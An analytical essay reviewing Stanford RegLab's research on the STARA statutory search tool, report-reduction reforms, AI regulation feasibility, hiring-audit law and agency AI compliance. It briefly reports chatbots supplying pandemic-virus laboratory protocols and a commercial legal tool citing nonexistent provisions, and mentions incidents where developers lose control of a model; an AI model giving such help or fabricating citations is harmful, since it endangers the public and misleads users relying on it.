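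Guha also co-wrote *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), whose title states a finding favourable to legal AI. Professors are well placed to spot bad law, so their preference is some evidence of quality, but they may prefer an answer without checking that it is accurate. The finding also provides little evidence about litigants who cannot judge the answers they receive.

### How STARA reads a legal code

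RegLab has also built a legal AI tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which automatically compiles lists of statutory provisions of a given kind, such as federal crimes. These lists are hard to compile by hand because the relevant provisions are scattered through millions of words. The US Justice Department set out to count federal crimes in 1982, and after two years its lawyers could offer only a rough guess of 3,000. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) describe STARA in *What Is the Law?*. Surani and Gailmard contributed equally, and Magesh and Ho are co-authors.

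STARA works in six steps:

1. It splits the code into its smallest numbered units, then regroups them into passages of around 1,000 words.
2. It attaches the context that each passage needs: its place in the code, the definitions of its terms, and any opening or closing words that belong to the same sentence.
3. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
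4. A broad keyword filter cuts the code down to several thousand candidates. The user can skip this step and search everything.
5. A language model reads each candidate, decides whether it meets the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.
6. The user reviews the results and removes duplicates.

The second step matters because many provisions are fragments. For example, one item in the US Code refers only to cost savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". STARA adds the definition of the corporation and the opening words, which show that the item belongs to a plan the President must send to Congress. In tests on federal crimes, precision was 58% for a basic version without such context and 98% for the full system. Recall was above 98% in every version, so the extra context mainly removed false alarms.

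The researchers compared STARA's results with three lists that people had compiled:

| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These are very good results, but both measures are less reliable than they look. Recall here is the share of already listed provisions that STARA found. True recall is lower if people and STARA tend to miss the same obscure provisions, which the authors acknowledge could happen because both use keywords.

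To measure precision, the team checked 50 random results from each search by hand. San Francisco's 94% is 47 out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The errors must be among the new finds, since the listed commissions are known to be real. If 6% of all 144 commissions were wrong, about nine of the 33 new finds, or roughly a quarter, would be errors. This is a rough estimate, because the raw results can include the same commission more than once.

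Duplicates have already caused one correction. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 federal criminal provisions, and the current one reports 1,983.

STARA easily beat the commercial tools in the same study. On federal crimes, Google's Gemini Deep Research had a recall of 14.4%, Westlaw's survey tool 7.2% and OpenAI's Deep Research 4.4%. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist. Surani and colleagues write that STARA found 17 times as many provisions as the best of these tools, but by their counts Gemini found 282, which makes the figure seven times. The two Deep Research products are also meant to summarise a selection of sources rather than list every one, so the comparison is a little unfair.

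### Provisions found and provisions repealed

One obvious use for a tool like this is finding old reporting requirements. For example, the Federal Reserve must still report to Congress every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, even though production of the coins for circulation stopped in 2012 and the Fed has been asking Congress to drop the requirement ever since.

San Francisco has gone furthest in acting on STARA's results. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office worked with RegLab to find every report that the city's laws require. The office says the municipal code and the Board of Supervisors' resolutions together run to nearly 16 million words. BABL AI's *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government "Policy Sludge" in Reform Push* puts the number of required reports at 528. City Attorney David Chiu consulted city departments and in 2025 proposed eliminating or consolidating 174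 of them, which is 33% of the total and, according to Daily Journal, about 36% of the requirements that the city could amend.

The supervisors took about a year to agree. In June 2026, Supervisor Myrna Melgar supported the aim but asked if the city should stop tracking whether women are paid the same as men, Mission Local (2026) reported. City attorney staff had reviewed the AI's findings by hand, but no accuracy score can settle what the city ought to know. The board passed the 362-page ordinance on July 21 by seven votes to four. Opponents said it was too broad for a single vote and objected to changes to surveillance reporting, according to Mission Local. Critics told San Francisco Public Press that routine records help residents find out what their government is doing.

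The figure of 174 comes from the 2025 proposal and includes reports that the city would merge or produce less often, so it is not the number of reports abolished.

At state level, the search has been much larger, but far less law has changed. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) ran STARA on the laws of all fifty states, about 500 million words, and found 41,925 provisions that may require 47,305 reports. STARA found 92% of the reports on one state's own list of more than 1,800. A broader prompt raised this to 97% but produced more false alarms. The 2025 accuracy figures do not apply to this search, because the team left out the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that STARA normally attaches.

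RegLab worked more closely with three of the states:

- In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order in July 2026 telling agencies to review outdated rules, reports and commissions. An official in her office called the tool "instrumental" in preparing the data. The order starts a review and does not itself repeal any statute.
- California is turning some paper reports into online dashboards. STARA found about 3,800 reporting requirements in the state's code, and about 30% of the recurring ones in a state database may never have produced a report.
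- In Maryland, four agencies reviewed their own reporting duties and marked nearly 20% for elimination or consolidation. These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to act on them.

*How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes the work in all three states and mentions no repeals. Finding a provision now costs very little. RegLab estimated that computing for the San Francisco commission search cost $0.86, compared with about $3,000 for people to do the same work. Deciding what to remove still takes staff time, consultation and votes.

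Cost and readership data can help with those decisions, but neither is enough alone. One California report on jet fuel takes 22 staff hours a quarter and gets five downloads a year. The state's technology plan takes 3,500 hours and costs about $871,700, but people downloaded it more than 31,000 times in eight months. A legislature that cut the most expensive reports first would cut the technology plan before the jet fuel report.

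### A lab that tests its own tool

RegLab built STARA, chose the tasks for testing it and marked the precision samples. When STARA seemed to miss a provision, the team decided whether STARA or the old list was wrong, and removed the provision from the test if it judged the list to be wrong. That is a sensible way to handle imperfect ground truth, but it gives a tool's makers some influence over its score. *There is no free benchmark* warns about this kind of discretion when vendors have it. RegLab isn't selling STARA, but its reputation and its partnerships with governments benefit when the tool does well.

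A newer test uses a more independent answer key. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA and two commercial tools on LaborBench, which draws on a list of state unemployment insurance requirements that US Department of Labor attorneys spent months compiling. Standard RAG systems had reached only 70% accuracy on its yes/no questions. The researchers report that STARA did substantially better than the commercial tools. The attorneys had no stake in STARA, but the researchers did, since all four are at Stanford and Ho is one of them.

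The lab makes outside checking easier by publishing its results, and Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* warns users that they may contain errors. Anyone comparing RegLab's figures will need to check what each one counts, because the lab has variously reported 10,954 federal reporting requirements, 8,652 unique ones and 6,814 sections of the US Code that contain them. The most useful next test would be for researchers with no tie to Stanford to compile their own list of provisions and then run STARA against it.

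In September 2026, California's Office of Data and Innovation chose RegLab as independent evaluator of the AskCA assistant. RegLab says it will both develop and apply the evaluation framework. This time the lab is judging someone else's product, which removes the main conflict of interest in the STARA tests. But it also works with the state government on reporting reform, so its independence would be easier to trust if it published the questions, the scoring rules and any unfavourable results.

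## Whether government can carry out AI rules

A rule about AI achieves little if companies cannot comply with it or officials cannot check whether they have. RegLab researchers have studied this problem by analysing proposed rules for companies and checking whether federal agencies carried out the rules on their own use of AI.

### The regulatory alignment problem

Computer scientists call it an "alignment problem" when an AI system pursues something other than what people want. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that AI rules can fail in a similar way. Gailmard, Surani, Bommasani and Ho are among the eleven authors.

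They describe two kinds of failure. In vertical misalignment, a rule does not achieve its own goal. For example, a law might require companies to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to hide information about individuals. If the law didn't specify how much noise, a company could comply while protecting almost nobody. In horizontal misalignment, a rule serves one goal but undermines another. To find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, an agency needs data on race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When the White House ordered federal agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported problems with data.

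The authors also ask whether anyone could carry out a rule. Technical feasibility depends on whether the necessary methods exist, and institutional feasibility depends on whether government has the staff, expertise and authority. They mostly leave aside whether Congress would pass the rule.

The paper's opening example is less convincing than its general argument. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots named four viruses that could cause a pandemic. The paper points out that the same four are on Wikipedia and suggests that inspecting laboratories might reduce the danger more than restricting language models. But the chatbots also supplied detailed laboratory protocols and troubleshooting advice, which the Wikipedia comparison does not cover. The comparison is also out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists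 help with developing bioweapons among the known failings of current systems. Inspecting laboratories may still be a good idea, but it is no longer a strong reason to leave the models unrestricted.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Disclosure rules make companies publish information about their AI systems. The technical obstacle is that some of this information does not exist, because researchers disagree about how to explain why a large model gave a particular answer, and developers cannot foresee every harm. The institutional obstacle is that someone has to check what companies publish. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels. In 1994, after regulators had cut back on random checks, Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

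A registration rule requires developers to give information to the government, usually before they may release or use a system. Lawmakers must first decide which systems to include. Many proposals base this choice on the amount of computing used to train a model, but this is a poor measure of risk because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Developers can also make a model more capable after registering it, by training it further or connecting it to other software.

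Officials might then face far more registrations than they could read. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, already hosted more than 120,000 models when the paper was written. Companies can also design products to stay just below a threshold, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when the United States restricted exports of its fastest chips to China. Even an established register's rules can be hard to enforce. In a sample of US clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing the sponsors.

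Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before building or releasing a system. Regulators can crash-test a car because they know how people drive, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Regulators would also have to decide which updates need a new licence. The institutional obstacle is finding enough experts to review applications, monitor developers and withdraw licences. The Food and Drug Administration already runs this kind of system for medical devices and had approved 950 that use AI by August 2024. It is experimenting with approving some future updates in advance. The authors worry that licensing would favour large companies, which can best afford it, and would keep out independent researchers who might find faults.

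An audit checks a system against a standard, but experts have not agreed on standards for many of the qualities lawmakers care about, such as fairness. Agreement can take decades. US government research on automated fingerprint matching began in 1967, and a standard for fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. The institutional obstacle is keeping auditors independent of the companies they inspect. In randomised trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when those companies were not paying them. Government could employ the auditors itself, but fewer than 1% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2022 went into public service.

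### An audit of a hiring tool

These problems combine in New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen CVs, and 400 men and 400 women apply. The software passes 160 men, or 40%, and 112 women, or 28%. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get an impact ratio:

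28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. New York City's rules require employers to publish the ratio but do not set a minimum, although Guha and colleagues write that the city's law relies on the 0.80 threshold.

The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by passing 16 more women. A vendor might instead remove whatever information favours men, even if it is the best predictor of who will do the job well. The ratio would improve, but the software would become less accurate, which is vertical misalignment. The ratio also does not show whether another tool would choose equally good employees with less effect on women, which is often the question in a discrimination lawsuit. The auditor needs data on applicants' sex and race, so the law conflicts with the goal of collecting less personal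 data.

Ensuring that auditors are independent is also difficult. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still chooses the auditor. Pymetrics, a hiring software company, lobbied for the law. It had earlier advertised a "neutral third party" audit of its own product, but it had framed the audit's questions itself. HireVue, another vendor, let people read its audit only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement.

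The early results were poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs are exempt because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Guha and colleagues were right to expect trouble, but they focused on metrics and auditors. A bigger weakness may be that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

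### What the authors recommend, and the case for licensing

Guha and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Government should collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use.
- Independent auditors should check companies' claims, under an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies.
- Congress should not create a single AI regulator, because at least eight agencies already regulate AI in their own fields.
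- Lawmakers should not assume that others can easily turn principles such as fairness into neutral technical rules.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier summary of the argument, says that reporting and audits would help government learn about risks without drastically increasing its capacity. This is more plausible for reporting than for audits. The accounting board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, even though financial auditors have far more experience and clearer standards than AI auditors.

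Supporters of licensing can reply that reports of harm come too late if the first serious accident could kill thousands of people. Researchers at OpenAI have compared the most dangerous models to medicines, which companies must show are safe before selling them. They also suggest licensing development itself, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

A second reply, supported by evidence in the article, is that rules can create the capacity they need. US accounting standards became uniform only after regulators required public companies to have audits, following the 1929 stock market crash. The FDA approved its first AI device in 1995 and 221 in 2023 alone. If lawmakers had waited for a mature profession or a fully staffed agency, they might have waited indefinitely.

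These replies are persuasive for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and licensing only those would also keep the number of applications manageable. They are much less persuasive for hiring software or legal research tools, which are numerous and whose errors people can often correct. They also don't establish what test a model should have to pass.

Later events support some of the article's other warnings. The European Union's AI Act relies on European standards bodies to spell out many of the duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, partly because the standards were not ready. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, uses a computing threshold of the kind the article criticised, but it sensibly requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year.

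### Did agencies follow their own AI rules?

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tested government's capacity more directly by examining two executive orders and a statute that imposed AI duties on federal bodies. The 2019 order on AI leadership required agencies to support research and explain how they would regulate AI. The 2020 order on trustworthy AI required them to publish inventories of their own AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for a formal job category for AI specialists and guidance on buying and using AI.

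The researchers broke each document into individual instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall review". Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public records for evidence that someone had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. They also checked two publication duties agency by agency. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish AI plans had not done so, and roughly half or more had not published an inventory.

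The 88% figure is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the 40% figure. If an agency had to publish a plan and nobody can find it, the agency has failed at least part of that duty, even if a finished plan exists internally. The researchers did have to judge which agencies the duty covered. Other requirements could be met without leaving a public trace, such as "considering" a policy or including AI in a budget, so the true share of completed requirements may be well above 40%. An agency may also have had no AI to list, or the order may not have covered it.

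Inventories can also be incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory initially left out US Customs and Border Protection's use of facial recognition on travellers. The department added it after researchers pointed out the omission. Compiling inventories is difficult partly because agencies disagree about what counts as AI. Before the 2020 order, a team of about thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to compile a list of federal uses.

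Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of staff and expertise, weak leadership and vague instructions. They recommended that future rules state which agencies must comply, what counts as AI and what it means when an agency does not respond.

President Biden's 2023 executive order and the White House guidance that followed required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. RegLab and HAI repeated the exercise for these newer duties with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) uses records that were public by October 20, 2024.

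| Duty | Records checked | Agencies | Share with public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI plan (2019 order) | Late 2022 | 41 | 12% |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses (2020 order) | Late 2022 | Up to 220 | About half or fewer |
| Name a chief AI officer | October 2024 | 35 large agencies | 94% |
| Name a chief AI officer | October 2024 | All 266 examined | 30% |
| Publish a compliance plan or a statement about AI use | October 2024 | 35 large agencies | 86% |
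| Publish a compliance plan or a statement about AI use | October 2024 | All 266 examined | 21% |

The white paper presents the rise from 12% to 86% as a significant improvement. There was progress, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 86% covers only large agencies, and it includes those that published late and those that simply declared that they did not use AI. Only 22 of the 35 large agencies (63%) met the deadline. Across all 266 agencies, 55 (21%) had published something.

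The documents also do not show how well agencies were managing AI. Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89% already had another major job. Among the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked. About 65% of agencies had made no specific budget request for AI, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be partly due to uncertainty about the federal budget.

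President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the month the white paper came out. New White House guidance that April kept the chief AI officers and again required compliance plans, so agencies did not lose all the capacity they had built. Brookings (2026) reports that inventories listed more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies by 2025, a fivefold increase in two years. Some of that growth must reflect greater use of AI rather than better reporting.

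RegLab has since turned to what agencies should do once they have an AI tool. In November 2026, Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho published a brief through Stanford HAI on how to evaluate AI in high-stakes public services.

### Reporting harm after release

Adverse event reporting means collecting reports of harm or failure after a product is in use. The FDA does this for medicines and devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration for flight safety. Under a similar system for AI, a hospital might report that a diagnostic tool had started missing tumours after an update. One report could be a fluke, but similar reports from ten hospitals would give a regulator reason to investigate.

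Guha and colleagues favour this approach because companies often learn about new risks before government does. Regulators would also not need to predict every danger. But they would have to know whether two reports concerned the same system, so Guha and colleagues suggest that registration could give each system a consistent identity. This is a better argument for registration than the hope that a register alone would reduce risk.

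Gailmard is the first author, with Drew Spence and Ho, of RegLab's fuller case for the idea, the brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025). They argue that a reporting system can start small and expand, and that its evidence can show where existing law is inadequate. They are probably right that it would cost less than licensing. But a count of reports cannot show how common a problem is unless regulators also know how many people use the AI system. Some harms will also go unreported because people do not realise that an AI system caused them. A tenant who misses a court deadline because of a chatbot's mistake may never learn that the advice was wrong.

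The same month, a working group convened at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Ho, Gailmard and Spence were among its authors, and Bommasani was a lead writer. It recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. This closely matches the RegLab brief, which shares three authors with the report.

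California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopts a narrower version. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. The definition covers only severe events, such as a death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. It would not cover the tenant's missed deadline or a biased hiring tool.

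The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, although the office must publish anonymised summaries. Outsiders will therefore learn less than they can from the FDA's public database. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but independent researchers will find it harder to notice a pattern that officials have missed.

Newsom's office said that the law builds on the report's recommendations. This is good evidence that the report influenced the law, but not that Ho or RegLab originated the reporting requirement. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included incident reporting in a federal proposal in 2023.

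### From rules for companies to rules for models

Guha has continued to work on regulation in *Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation*, which concerns rules for particular uses of AI. This approach fits the 2024 article's objection to a single AI regulator. It also avoids one of the main obstacles to licensing, because a regulator can test a hiring tool or a medical device for a known purpose.

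Henderson has asked how AI systems should interpret the rules that companies write for them. Anthropic, for example, trains its models using a written set of principles called a constitution. Such principles can be as ambiguous as statutes. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He, Henderson and others propose finding rules that reasonable readers interpret differently and rewriting them, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. They also propose giving the model instructions for interpretation, similar to the canons that judges use. Under one such canon, "cars, trucks and other vehicles" would probably not include aeroplanes, because the specific examples limit the general phrase.

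The researchers tested both remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, and both made judgements more consistent. Consistency is useful because a company cannot reliably predict how its model will behave if the same rule produces different answers. But consistent judgements can still be inaccurate, since every reader could agree on an interpretation that the rule's drafters never intended.

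Henderson also co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* with sixteen others, though not as a lead author. Kolt and colleagues propose three uses of law in designing AI systems. Developers could train systems to obey legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide the systems' decisions, and borrow legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. For instance, a system acting for someone might have to ask for clarification before exceeding its instructions. Kolt and colleagues treat obedience to law as a minimum standard and do not expect it to solve every safety problem.

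They distinguish this work from regulating companies, for which they cite the 2024 article by Guha and colleagues. But this work raises similar practical problems. If a developer in California sells a system to a company in Germany, and that company uses it to deal with customers in Brazil, someone has to decide which country's law the system should follow and then check that it does.
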